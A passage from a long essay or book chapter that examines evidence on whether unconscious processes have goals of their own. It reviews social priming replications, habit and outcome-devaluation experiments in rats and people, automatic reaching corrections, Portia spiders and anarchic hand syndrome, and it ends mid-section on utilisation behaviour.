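One or two failures can be bad luck, so both sides have tried to settle the matter by combining many studies.

Weingarten and colleagues collected 352 effects from 133 studies in which people came across words linked to an action or a goal. The average effect size (*d*) was about 0.35, half that of Bargh's original effect. At that size, a primed person would score higher than an unprimed one about 60% of the time. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues combined 862 effects, including some from words and pictures that don't name an action, such as "church" or an image of banknotes. They found an average of 0.37 and concluded that priming is real.

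The averages may be too high because journals prefer positive results. In Weingarten and colleagues' collection, published effects averaged 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.10. To correct for this, they used *trim-and-fill*, a method which assumes that the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect and adds imaginary studies where some seem to be missing. One version added nine studies and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Another added 58 and lowered it to 0.21.

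Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, instead counted only close replications, in which researchers follow an earlier experiment as exactly as they can. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The findings concern *social priming* in general, which includes the priming of goals but also effects such as walking slowly after reading about old age. Of the 18 replications whose team included one of the original authors, 12 succeeded, and the average *d* was 0.40. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average *d* was 0.002.

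The gap between 0.37 and 0.002 arises partly from how statistical significance works in small studies. The studies that Weingarten and colleagues collected had about 24 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.58. If the true effect is 0.33, four studies in five will get no significant result, and the rest will overstate the effect by three quarters or more. If researchers publish mainly the significant results, readers will see a large effect. They would see much the same if the true effect were zero, because enough small studies will produce some significant results of that size by chance.

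Weingarten and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that when most studies are too small, most replications will fail even if the effect is real. That could reasonably explain a few failures, but not 52. If each independent team had had only a one-in-five chance of success, we would expect about ten successes, and the probability of none would be roughly one in 100,000. If the effect were real and of that size, each team's chance should have been higher than one in five, because the replications were generally larger than the original studies.

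Defenders of priming can still argue that the replications didn't reproduce the right conditions. Weingarten and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have cared about the goal. Others have suggested that researchers need skill to produce priming. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that this skill would have to be very rare, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and that the 52 attempts would all need to have missed the right conditions. I think they are right about priming as a general phenomenon, but their argument doesn't rule out that a prime can activate a particular goal in people who care about it.

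The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes a related complaint about Dai and colleagues in Replication Index's *Priming*, a blog post of August 2026. He argues that combining a biased set of studies cannot remove the bias. Only three of the 224 reports in the collection were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to a plan before seeing the data. By his account, the preregistered studies had an average effect of 0.02. Dai and colleagues treated this as inconclusive because there were so few of them, and Schimmack thinks they would have been less cautious about a positive result. He has a point about the double standard, though three reports are very few.

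His other main objection is that we can't predict the next study's result from an average above zero. For money priming, a 2019 meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues summarise found an average effect of 0.31, but the true effects seemed to vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.34. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.36 and 0.98, and nearly one in five is below zero. Someone planning a new experiment could hardly predict which direction the effect would go.

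The two sides are partly answering different questions. The meta-analysts ask whether primes have some effect on average, and they rely on statistical corrections to account for unpublished failures. The critics ask whether there is a procedure that works when other researchers try it. The critics' question is better for finding out whether a process inside a person has a goal, because we can't study how a process behaves under changed conditions until we can reliably start it.

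### A runner on the wall

The most promising candidates for such a procedure have come from workplace studies. In 2009, Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham randomly assigned 80 employees to see a picture of a runner winning a race or no such picture, and those who saw the runner performed better (*d* = 0.43). In *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023), Latham and three colleagues pooled 43 effects of primed achievement goals and found an average of 0.44, or 0.42 for performance alone.

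In *Gary Latham*, another Replication Index post from that August, Schimmack sorted the effects by who had produced them. Latham and his close collaborators had succeeded 78% of the time, and everyone else 24%. Mac Giolla and colleagues found the same pattern. Schimmack asked Latham whether he had unpublished failures. Latham said he had none, and that his studies probably worked because he ran pilot studies first.

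Pilot studies could help, for instance by showing which picture people find inspiring. But Schimmack also points out that Latham's first three results were all barely significant and almost identical in strength, even though one study had 80 participants and another had 20. He puts the chance of such similar results at about 1%. Four later studies by Itzchakov and Latham found that the picture worked better when people also got feedback on their performance. Without feedback, the pooled effect was 0.13, and the margin of error included zero.

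If the effect of combining a picture with feedback replicates, it will be useful to employers but less useful as evidence of an unconscious goal, because people who get feedback know how well they are doing and have good reason to think about whether they want to do better.

### What the participants didn't notice

Even if some of these effects are real, researchers who call them "unconscious" could mean that the person didn't notice the prime, didn't notice the goal, or had a goal that was not her own. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

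Bargh's participants saw the achievement words that served as primes, since they had to find and circle them. According to Schimmack, 84% of the effects that Dai and colleagues collected came from visible primes. The participants were supposed to be unaware that the words affected what they did next. *Non-conscious processes in changing health-related behaviour* defines non-conscious behaviour in this way, as behaviour whose link to what prompted it goes unnoticed by the person. This unawareness is limited. A shopper may buy bread because she smelled baking, and not know that the smell influenced her, but she still knows that she wants bread.

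Researchers usually check for this kind of unawareness with a *funnel debriefing*, a series of questions that starts broad and becomes more specific. In the first experiment by Harris and colleagues, three of 106 people guessed that the achievement words were related to the later puzzles, which suggests that people often miss the connection. But only 38% of the effects in the collection by Dai and colleagues came from studies that used a funnel debriefing.

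Primes that nobody can see would be stronger evidence that goals can be activated without awareness. Weingarten and colleagues found them no less effective than visible ones. The average effect was 0.40 for invisible primes and 0.30 for visible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Schimmack thinks invisible primes don't affect behaviour at all. It is also hard to show that people didn't see the primes. Experimenters often ask people to identify the flashed words in a separate test, and conclude that the words were invisible if people do no better than chance. But a short test may be too weak to detect that people saw a little.

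People who don't notice a cue can still be aware of the goal it affects. Someone who has been asked to find as many words as she can knows that she is trying to find words. The achievement list may make her try harder without her knowing why, but at most it strengthens a goal she already knew she had.

Bargh's second experiment comes closer to showing an unnoticed goal. Participants played a game in which they took fish from a shared lake and could put some back. Seeing words about cooperation made them put back more, as did an explicit instruction to cooperate. Afterwards they rated how committed they had been to cooperating. The ratings matched the behaviour of people who had received the instruction, but not of those who had only seen the words. The second group may have had a goal they couldn't report. Alternatively, the question may have meant less to them because they had never heard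 cooperation mentioned as an aim and had put fish back because it seemed sensible.

Other positive results suggest that people noticed the goal. Aarts and Custers's participants reported wanting the goal more after its hidden pairing with positive feeling. Itzchakov and Latham reported that the goals people set for themselves partly explained the picture's effect. In cases like these, the person is aware of the goal but not of where it came from.

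The three claims therefore have very unequal support. Ordinary word priming replicates and shows that things can influence us without our noticing the influence, but it concerns how fast we recognise words. The same modest claim about behaviour has some support from averages and from original laboratories, but none from the 52 independent replications. No independently replicated result shows that a person had a goal without being aware of it.

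### Goals with interests of their own

Julie Huang and John Bargh make the much bolder claim in *The Selfish Goal* (2014) that an active goal steers a person's attention, judgement and behaviour towards its own completion, even at the expense of the person's other interests. They take the title and the analogy from Richard Dawkins's idea that natural selection favours genes that get themselves copied, whether or not this is good for the animals that carry them.

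A woman who has spent the day competing for a contract might play a board game with her small son that evening and try hard to win, even though nothing she cares about depends on the result and her son is close to tears. She will be sorry later. Huang and Bargh would say that a goal that became active during the day is still guiding her behaviour. Once that goal is complete or a stronger one replaces it, she will be kind to him again, and an onlooker may find her inconsistent.

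The model's four main predictions are that goals can operate without awareness, that the most active goal changes what a person notices and does, that conscious and unconscious goals work in similar ways, and that behaviour will look inconsistent over time because different goals are most active at different times. If the third prediction is right and conscious goals also produce persistence and resumption, these behaviours can't show that a goal is unconscious. That evidence has to come from what people say when questioned afterwards.

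Huang and Bargh write that goals influence people *as if* the goals were selfish. It would be odd to say that a goal literally wants to complete itself, since the woman is the one trying to win. The inconsistency doesn't show that the goal belongs to anyone else, either, because people often want things that conflict. If she wants to win and also wants her son to be happy, both goals may be hers.

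One reply to the model is that such goals begin in conscious choices. Bargh himself held this view when he introduced the idea of automatic goals in 1990. He proposed that if someone repeatedly chooses the same goal in the same situation, the situation comes to activate the goal without a further choice. On this view, the businesswoman competes automatically because she has so often decided to compete. Her automatic goal would then come from her earlier goals, much as a driver's automatic stop at a red light comes from her earlier decisions to obey the law.

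But a goal that began with a conscious choice may not remain a derived purpose. Like the child's love of music in the previous section, it may outlast the plan behind it. It is still derived if the pursuit depends on the choice that started it. If the woman sincerely decided that she no longer cared about beating people, and the sight of a rival still set her competing, the goal would no longer depend on that choice.

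In *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, Srinivasan (2014) describes the mind as a set of nested control systems. Higher levels are typically conscious and deal with distant ends, while lower levels deal with what is happening right now. On this view, a prime may affect behaviour only because the person's current conscious goal has already switched on the lower processes that the prime acts on. Even people who see only a flicker on a screen have consciously agreed to do a task. So the unconscious goal, if there is one, isn't autonomous.

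This fits the experiments well. The word searchers were already trying to find words, and the students with the handgrip were already trying to follow an instruction. Neither prime gave them a new task. If Srinivasan is right, the lower process has at least a derived purpose. It might also have a subordinate goal, like the driver's goal of finding petrol. He leaves open whether unconscious goals exist at all.

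His view could also be tested against Huang and Bargh's by distracting people from the conscious task. If the effect of a prime depends on that task, the distraction should weaken or remove it. A goal that ran by itself should be less affected. Evidence for such a goal would also be more convincing if the prime made people do something that interfered with what they had consciously set out to do.

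Hans Marien and colleagues looked for interference of that kind in *Unconscious Goal Activation and the Hijacking of the Executive Function* (2012). They flashed words for goals such as socialising, then gave people a demanding, unrelated task. People did worse at the task, as though the primed goal were using up some of the attention it needed. This is the closest finding in this literature to a part of the mind working against the person's present aim. Srinivasan objects that the only evidence that nobody saw the words was that people failed to identify them in a separate test. Doing a task badly also isn't the same as pursuing another goal. To pass the previous section's test of independence, the process would also have to look for ways to socialise, and try another when the first was blocked.

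There is some evidence about whose goals primes activate. Weingarten and colleagues found larger priming effects when people valued the outcome (0.44) than when they didn't (0.21). The average effect was 0.63 in experiments that deliberately raised the outcome's value and −0.06 in those that lowered it. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect of words that named it, but not of words like "church". Some researchers have reported that words about drinks make people drink more only if they are already thirsty. All of this evidence comes from the same doubtful literature, and 89% of the studies that Dai and colleagues collected did not vary value.

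We would expect a goal to be sensitive to value, and studies of habit test for this more directly through outcome devaluation. But in these experiments, what matters is the value to the person. The word "cola" works because she is thirsty, and "win" works because she is ambitious. If these results are sound, the primes make people pursue something they already wanted rather than giving them a foreign goal.

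## Experiments on habits and automatic movements

A process that pursues a goal should stop when the goal is no longer worth reaching, and should change course when the goal moves. Researchers can seldom test this with primed goals because they can't reliably trigger the process, but habits and reaching movements are much easier to trigger. Researchers have spoiled the food a rat was working for, and moved a target while somebody was reaching for it.

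### The robot and the cookie

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An onlooker would probably say its goal is to rid the world of blue things. But if a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot shoots yellow things and does nothing to resist the lens or correct for it. Alexander concludes that the robot is only carrying out its builders' program and isn't minimising anything, though the builders may have had a goal, such as killing enemies in blue uniforms.

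But failing in a strange situation doesn't prove that something has no goal. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai imagines a different robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. This robot chooses its actions for their expected results, but it would shoot the hologram too, because its model doesn't include projectors. To tell the two robots apart, we would have to look inside them or see what happens when they learn something new. Alexander considers the second test. He imagines giving his robot human-level intelligence and teaching it how projectors work, and it keeps shooting the hologram because nothing it has learned can affect the laser.

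Alexander applies a similar test to people. He imagines a dieter who is tempted by a cookie in a shop and has two buttons. The red one would send the cookie straight to the dieter's stomach, and the green one would remove the urge to eat it. Alexander says that in the dieter's place he would have no urge to press the red button and would press the green one without hesitation. But a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, and would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. Alexander therefore calls the boy's wish a preference and the dieter's urge only a tendency, like the tendency of some tornadoes to hit towns.

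This conclusion depends on knowing what the urge is for. The dieter can't taste a cookie that goes straight to his stomach, so if he wants the taste, we should expect him to ignore the red button. He might press a button that put the cookie in his mouth.

The green button test depends on people wanting to keep the goals they have. The boy does, but a hungry man who can't sleep and has an empty kitchen would gladly press a button that removed his hunger, even though he really does want food.

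The test also leaves the choice to the whole person. The dieter presses the green button because he cares more about his diet than about the cookie. If some part of him had the goal of eating cookies, that part might not influence which button he pressed. So the test can show that, on reflection, he doesn't want to eat the cookie, but it can't rule out that some part of him has that goal.

### Making the reward worthless

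For decades, psychologists have run a test on rats that is related to Alexander's hypothetical buttons. In *outcome devaluation*, they make the result of an action worthless but leave the animal as free to perform it as before. They then measure what the animal does, so the test doesn't rely on self-report.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received another type of food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then put half the rats off the food they had earned and the other half off the free food. Researchers typically do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced any food. Rats that had been put off the earned food pressed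 less than those that had been put off the free food, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within each session.

The rats got no food in the final test so that they couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered the pressing, the change in the food would have made no difference. Listlessness from the illness can't alone explain why the rats pressed less, since both groups had been ill and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The simplest explanation is that something in the rats stood for the food and helped to control the pressing.

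In 1982, Adams found that this control could disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing the lever pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as if the food were still good. Before the devaluation, an observer would have had little reason to think that only some of the rats were pressing to get food. Psychologists call what the overtrained rats were doing a *habit*. It may still have come with one of Castelfranchi's triggered expectations, but the value of the food no longer controlled it.

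Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits when they no longer experience a link between how fast they press and how much food they get, not because of the amount of training itself. Well-practised rats lose this experience because they press quickly and steadily. When experimenters arrange from the start that pressing faster brings hardly any more food, rats form habits after much less training.

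Later experiments also suggest that repetition alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, a very noticeable cue for the rats. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that after at least 100 sessions, 44 rats trained to press a lever for alcohol still pressed it less when they had just been drinking alcohol.

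### Dickinson's two conditions

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes Dickinson's two-part definition of goal-directed action as the basis of the devaluation test. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome against its current needs and use that evaluation to decide whether to act. These are roughly a belief condition and a desire condition. The passenger's braking routine seems to fail the belief condition, since she presses her foot to the floor even though she knows there is no pedal there.

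The desire condition may be too strict. Suppose a man eats melon for the first time and is violently ill that night. The next day he is thirsty and walks to the market to buy another melon, not knowing that the taste will now revolt him. Melon no longer meets his needs, but he is clearly walking to the market to get one.

Dickinson could reply that the relevant value is the one the man currently gives to melon, which hasn't changed yet. That seems right, but it makes the condition harder to test. If someone keeps working for a reward that experimenters think they have made worthless, he may be acting out of habit, or he may still want the reward. The experimenters need evidence other than the fact that he continued to tell which it is.

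### Looking for habits in people

This problem has turned out to be serious in research on people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack, then had them eat one kind until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days of training did not. Adams's result seemed to hold for people too.

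De Wit and colleagues twice tried to repeat this experiment and also tried three other procedures, but longer training did not reliably produce habits in any of them. In one procedure, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. The students pressed the pedal for that side 74% less, and the pedal for the other side only 2% less. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal did not differ reliably from those who had practised twice with each.

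In the second repetition of the snack experiment, people in the three-day group pressed the keys an average of 11,407 times during training, compared with 2,105 in the one-day group. The three-day average was more than twenty times the number of rewards Adams's overtrained rats had received. Both groups cut back to a similar extent on the snack they were full of.

The people with more practice did report more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. The groups clearly differed on only this one of four questions about automaticity, so it is weak evidence. But it suggests that an action can start to feel automatic while its outcome still matters. The same could be true of the driver's braking, so braking without thinking doesn't show that she does it out of habit in Dickinson's sense.

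Two more teams failed to repeat the 2009 result, but they found that most people in both training groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. They suggested that one day of training is enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a less surprising explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it immediately, so they may have been saving it for later. They may also have kept pressing because they were bored or wanted to do well in the experiment.

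To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Far fewer of their 107 participants kept pressing for it, and extra training still made no difference. People who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep pressing. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier studies and found that people had pressed more when the devaluation had worked less well on them. Much of what looked like habit was probably people pursuing a goal that the experimenters hadn't managed to remove.

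Other researchers have instead tested the belief condition, by changing what the action does without changing the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments. In the first, 50 people could press a key once a second. During training, a press had a 60% chance of producing coins, and waiting never produced any. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance, but waiting had a 90% chance, so it was better to do nothing. People pressed at about 90% of opportunities during training. In the test, they pressed at 38% of opportunities after 24 two-minute blocks of practice and 36% after only six. The other two experiments also showed no effect of extra practice.

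Some attempts to induce habits in people have succeeded. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023), 133 people played a phone game in their own time. Each time they opened it, they paid a little gold to search for more, and the experimenters would exchange the gold for real money. One group learned on the third day, and two others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full and they could keep nothing they found until the next day. According to the researchers' statistical model, searches fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the group with short training, but only to 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training.

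This is the effect that habit researchers had been looking for, though the evidence for it isn't entirely secure. When Gera and colleagues scored how well each player had adjusted, the average was almost the same after short training (0.47) as after long training (0.45). The game also required at least five searches a day, and the researchers suspect that some people paid for extra ones to be sure of staying in it. If so, those people were still pursuing a goal, which was to stay in the game rather than to find gold.

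People may also have habits that stay hidden because they have time to overrule them. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised responses for 4 or 20 days and then had to learn different ones. They tended to make the old response when they had little time to prepare, more so after longer practice, but made the new one when they had more time. Several teams have replicated the finding that people make the old response under time pressure. But when Rafei and colleagues trained people for six days and 1,440 rounds, then combined time pressure with either devaluation or relearning, the two tests gave different results.

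*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports an effect of overtraining within a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and nobody has yet checked whether the task's results match other measures of habit.

The experiments with time pressure suggest that practice links a cue to a movement, and that the person's current goals usually override this link. If so, a habit that isn't overridden is not a competing goal. The people who made the old response didn't look for other ways to get the result it used to bring. They pressed the wrong key, and would probably have pressed the right one if they'd had another third of a second.

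### Does the value have to be felt?

In the 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson proposed that outcomes get their value through conscious experience, which would tie even a rat's goals to consciousness. They thought that an animal's knowledge of what its actions produce is separate from the bodily systems that react to food, and that conscious experience connects the two. The man in the market knows how to get a melon, and his body is ready to reject it, but he keeps wanting it until he takes a bite and feels disgusted.

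Balleine and Dickinson propose that the animal must have consciously felt how good or bad the outcome is, but that the goal could then guide its behavior without awareness. Searle, by contrast, requires that the goal itself could become conscious.

Rats sometimes behave like the man in the market. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. The next day, the rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. Similarly, a rat that has learned to press a lever when hungry won't necessarily press it less when full, unless it has already eaten the reward while full.

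The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one reward with illness once. The rats did less of the action that had earned that reward, although they hadn't tasted the reward again.

Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close an action is to the reward. In their own earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. After a single illness, the rats in the earlier experiments pushed the panel less, even without tasting the food again, but pressed the lever as much as before.

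To test this explanation, the researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order to get sugar water, either pressing a lever and then pulling a chain or the reverse. Half had the injection immediately afterwards, and half had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day without sugar water, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has experienced, whereas the second depends on a simpler kind of conditioning that responds directly to the change in the reward.

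If that is right, performing an action less after its reward is devalued isn't enough to show that the action is goal-directed. The rats' last step adjusted fastest, but it depended least on what they had learned about the reward's value. A sequence of movements that looks like the pursuit of one goal may contain both goal-directed steps and steps that aren't.

In 1995, Balleine, Garner and Dickinson tested the role of the feeling more directly. They gave rats an anti-nausea drug while the rats tasted a food that had earlier been followed by illness. The rats later worked harder for this food than for another food that they had tasted again without the drug. So tasting the food again makes a rat work less for it only if the rat reacts badly to the taste.

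This supports the idea that rats learn the value of a food from their reaction to it, but not the idea that the reaction must be conscious. A nauseous rat's brain receives signals from its gut, and those signals might change the value of the food whether or not the rat feels anything. The drug would block the learning in either case. Balleine and Dickinson propose a plausible function for consciousness, but nobody has found a way to take away a rat's feeling of nausea without changing the rest of the reaction.

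### A hand that follows its target

A habitual movement continues after its result has lost its value. In reaching, by contrast, the hand may still move skilfully toward a target after the person has decided to stop.

In 1986, Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc asked people who couldn't see their own hands to point at a light that appeared off to one side. When a light appears there, the eyes jump towards it, and people see very little during the jump. On half the trials, the experimenters moved the light roughly a tenth further away while the eyes were moving. People's hands went to the new position, and took no longer than when the light had been there from the start. Yet the people didn't notice that the light had moved, and couldn't tell even when they had to guess.

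Some process in these people registered where the light was and compared it with where their hand was going, so by the feedback account it had a goal. It also involved a representation of the light's position that they couldn't report. But there was no conflict, because they wanted to touch the light and the correction helped them do it, although their conscious aim didn't specify the position to the centimetre.

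Pisella and colleagues (2000) had people point quickly at a target that sometimes jumped to one side as the hand set off. Some were told to stop the movement immediately if the target jumped, but they often failed to stop, and their hands veered towards the new position. This happened in fast movements, whereas slower ones left enough time to stop. When a switch of colours rather than a jump signalled the target's new position, people didn't make these involuntary corrections. Pisella and colleagues called the process an "automatic pilot" for the hand.

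Day and Lyon (2000) measured how quickly the hand automatically adjusts when a target moves. They asked people to move their hand in the *opposite* direction if the target moved. The earliest change in the hand's path began 125 to 160 milliseconds after the target moved and was still towards the target. Changes that began later than 160 milliseconds went in the intended direction, so the hand went against the person's intention for only a few hundredths of a second.

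There is some reason to say that the automatic pilot had the goal of reaching the target, even though the person was trying not to. The correction isn't a fixed movement like a blink, since its direction and size depend on where the target goes. It also continues when the person no longer wants it, so it passes one of the tests for a goal of its own. In Frankfurt's terms, the person isn't guiding her hand at that moment.

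But the automatic pilot was working only because she had decided to point; our hands don't reach for everything that moves. When she starts to reach, she sets the process going and determines which object it follows. It then carries out her original aim without taking account of the exception she has agreed to. A colleague who leaves to deliver a letter before you decide not to send it isn't working against you, because he doesn't know you've changed your mind. The correction is similar, except that you could phone the colleague, whereas the automatic pilot apparently can't take in a new instruction in so short a time.

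The instruction to stop resembles devaluation, because touching the target was worth something before it jumped and nothing afterwards. The hand's correction was very sensitive to the change in position but not to this change in value. So a process can adjust how it reaches an end without being sensitive to whether the end is worth reaching. An overtrained rat's lever pressing is also insensitive to the value of the food, but it doesn't show the same precise adjustment to a moving target, which is a reason not to treat all "automatic" processes alike. The automatic pilot has a goal in the torpedo's sense, but it fails Dickinson's desire condition.

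Pisella and colleagues also tested a patient with damage on both sides of the brain to the posterior parietal cortex, which lies towards the back. She could still pursue the same goal without the automatic pilot, but she could correct her movements only slowly and deliberately. This makes the automatic pilot look more like a tool for carrying out her goals than a competing process with goals of its own.

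### The spider's detour

Someone who saw only the hand's path might think the person had noticed the jump and decided to follow it. The detours of Okasha's *Portia* spiders look even more like planning. In a typical experiment, a spider stands on a platform from which it can see its prey and two raised walkways. One walkway leads to the prey, and the other has a gap. The spider looks around for a while, climbs down, and usually goes to the complete walkway.

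Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) watched which way the spiders turned while they were looking. Much of what they saw fitted the rule about horizontal lines. The spider looks along a line leading away from the prey, keeps turning in the same direction until the line ends, and then turns back towards the prey. If its gaze follows the broken walkway, it soon reaches the gap and the spider turns back. If its gaze follows the complete walkway, it travels all the way to the start. The spider therefore spends more time looking at the complete route, and it tends to walk towards what it has been looking at, so it doesn't need to imagine the journey or compare the two routes.

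The rule explains the spider's choice of route, but the spider may still have a goal. In 2014, Cross and Jackson let *Portia* spiders look at a dead spider that they could have leapt on, then hid it behind a shutter for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, significantly fewer spiders leapt if the prey had been replaced with a different type than if it was the same. Turning the same prey to face another way made no clear difference. The spiders seem to have kept some representation of the kind of prey they had seen.

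The detour may therefore combine a simple rule for choosing a route with a representation of the prey at the end of it. Similarly, the fielder runs by a simple rule but still wants to catch the ball.

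## Clinical cases of action against the person's own aims

In the reaching experiments, a hand went against its owner's instructions for a few hundredths of a second. After some brain injuries, a hand can do so for much longer and perform actions as complicated as taking an ice cream from the person eating it. Patients often say the hand has a will of its own, so these cases look like some of the best candidates for a process with a goal the person doesn't share.

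### The hand that took the ice cream

*The anarchic hand* (Della Sala, 2005) describes a dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. Her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her any more, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell on the floor in the struggle. She apologised and blamed the hand, which she said often did as it pleased.

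Neurologists call this condition *anarchic hand* or *alien hand*. Della Sala prefers "anarchic" because patients know the hand is theirs and disown only its actions.

Another patient, Mrs GC, had the problem in her right hand. Eight years before she came to Della Sala, an artery in her brain burst, and she had a stroke after a surgeon tried to clip it. Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler report in *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand a longitudinal study* that she had damage to both frontal lobes, including the inner surface of the left one, and to the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Mrs GC complained that the hand did what it wanted, and she sometimes hit it or spoke to it angrily.

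One explanation is that such a patient contains two agents. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left can speak. If the connection between the hemispheres fails, the right one might use the left hand for purposes the speaking hemisphere knows nothing about. But some right-handed people have an anarchic *right* hand. As Della Sala points out, a broken connection can't explain this, because their left hemisphere both plans skilled movements and controls that hand.

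He thinks the hand has lost a restraint. He and his colleagues reviewed 39 published cases and found that most patients had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe opposite the hand, centred on the *supplementary motor area*. In one experiment, monkeys pressed the same sequence of buttons either by following lights or from memory. Cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, while cells in the premotor cortex, further out on the side of the brain, were more active when they followed the lights. Damage to the supplementary motor area might therefore leave the opposite hand under the control of a system that responds to whatever is in view, such as an ice cream.

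Two experiments support the idea that objects trigger the hand. In *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013) found that a patient's alien right hand responded faster to pictures of objects that invited action with that hand. *Visual affordances direct action* describes ES, a patient with problems in both hands, who had to use her left hand for objects on the left and her right hand for objects on the right. Whether she reached with the wrong hand depended on how familiar the object was and where the cup's handle was. According to *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup*, she made these errors when she had to grasp the cup but not when she had to point at it, and turning the cup upside down weakened the effect. So the handle seems to have drawn her hand mainly when she was already trying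 to pick up a cup. Similarly, the automatic pilot in the reaching experiments corrected a person's hand only if the person had decided to point.

If Mrs GP's hand had the goal of getting ice cream, it should have tried something else when her right hand got in the way, such as waiting until the right hand was busy or reaching for another dish. If the sight of the ice cream triggered a grab, the hand should have done nothing further once the ice cream was out of sight. Della Sala's account ends with the ice cream on the floor, so we don't know what the hand did next, which could have helped us tell these explanations apart.

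A patient described in Brain & Life's *What is alien hand syndrome* came closer to testing this. A stroke had damaged the inner part of his left frontal lobe and some of his corpus callosum, and his right hand would wake him by grabbing at his body. He pushed his bed against the wall to trap it. If the hand had a goal, it should have worked its way free or found another way to achieve it, but apparently the man only needed to keep it still. This is only an anecdote. Buxbaum, Giovannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Reduced endogenous control in alien hand syndrome*, point out that even the common observation that nearby objects trigger the hand's movements had received little experimental confirmation.

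Lost restraint is a weaker explanation when one hand undoes what the other is doing. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* reports on a fifteen-year-old girl who injured her corpus callosum in a road accident. She once had to buy a ham because her left hand wouldn't let go of it. When she tried to open a door with her right hand, her left hand would shut it. Her grip on the ham looks like a triggered grasp, but the sight of a door doesn't explain why her left hand did the opposite of what she intended.

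*Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) reports the usual explanation for such cases, that the injury leaves two independent units, each able to plan and act. Mark also suggests that the silent hemisphere may simply react, impulsively, to movements that the other hemisphere starts. In several patients, the left hand intervened and did what somebody had just asked the right hand to do. We could test the two explanations by having someone else open the door. The girl's left hand should still shut it if its goal is a closed door, but should leave it alone if it is reacting to her right hand.

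In *Anarchy in the brain*, Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024) propose instead that the patients mainly lose awareness of their own intentions. The left hand of one of their three patients, VR, went into the pocket of a doctor's white coat during an examination. Pacella and colleagues think that the brain does plan such movements in some way, but that the patient isn't aware of being their source. This would explain why the movement felt foreign to VR, but not why she would have intended to put her hand in the doctor's pocket.

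### "Because it is here"

In *utilisation behaviour*, a patient feels compelled to use whatever objects are at hand. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described it in 1983. One of his patients, a 52-year-old woman, picked up a syringe from some medical instruments in his surgery. Lhermitte took off his jacket and undid his trousers, and she bent down to give him the injection.

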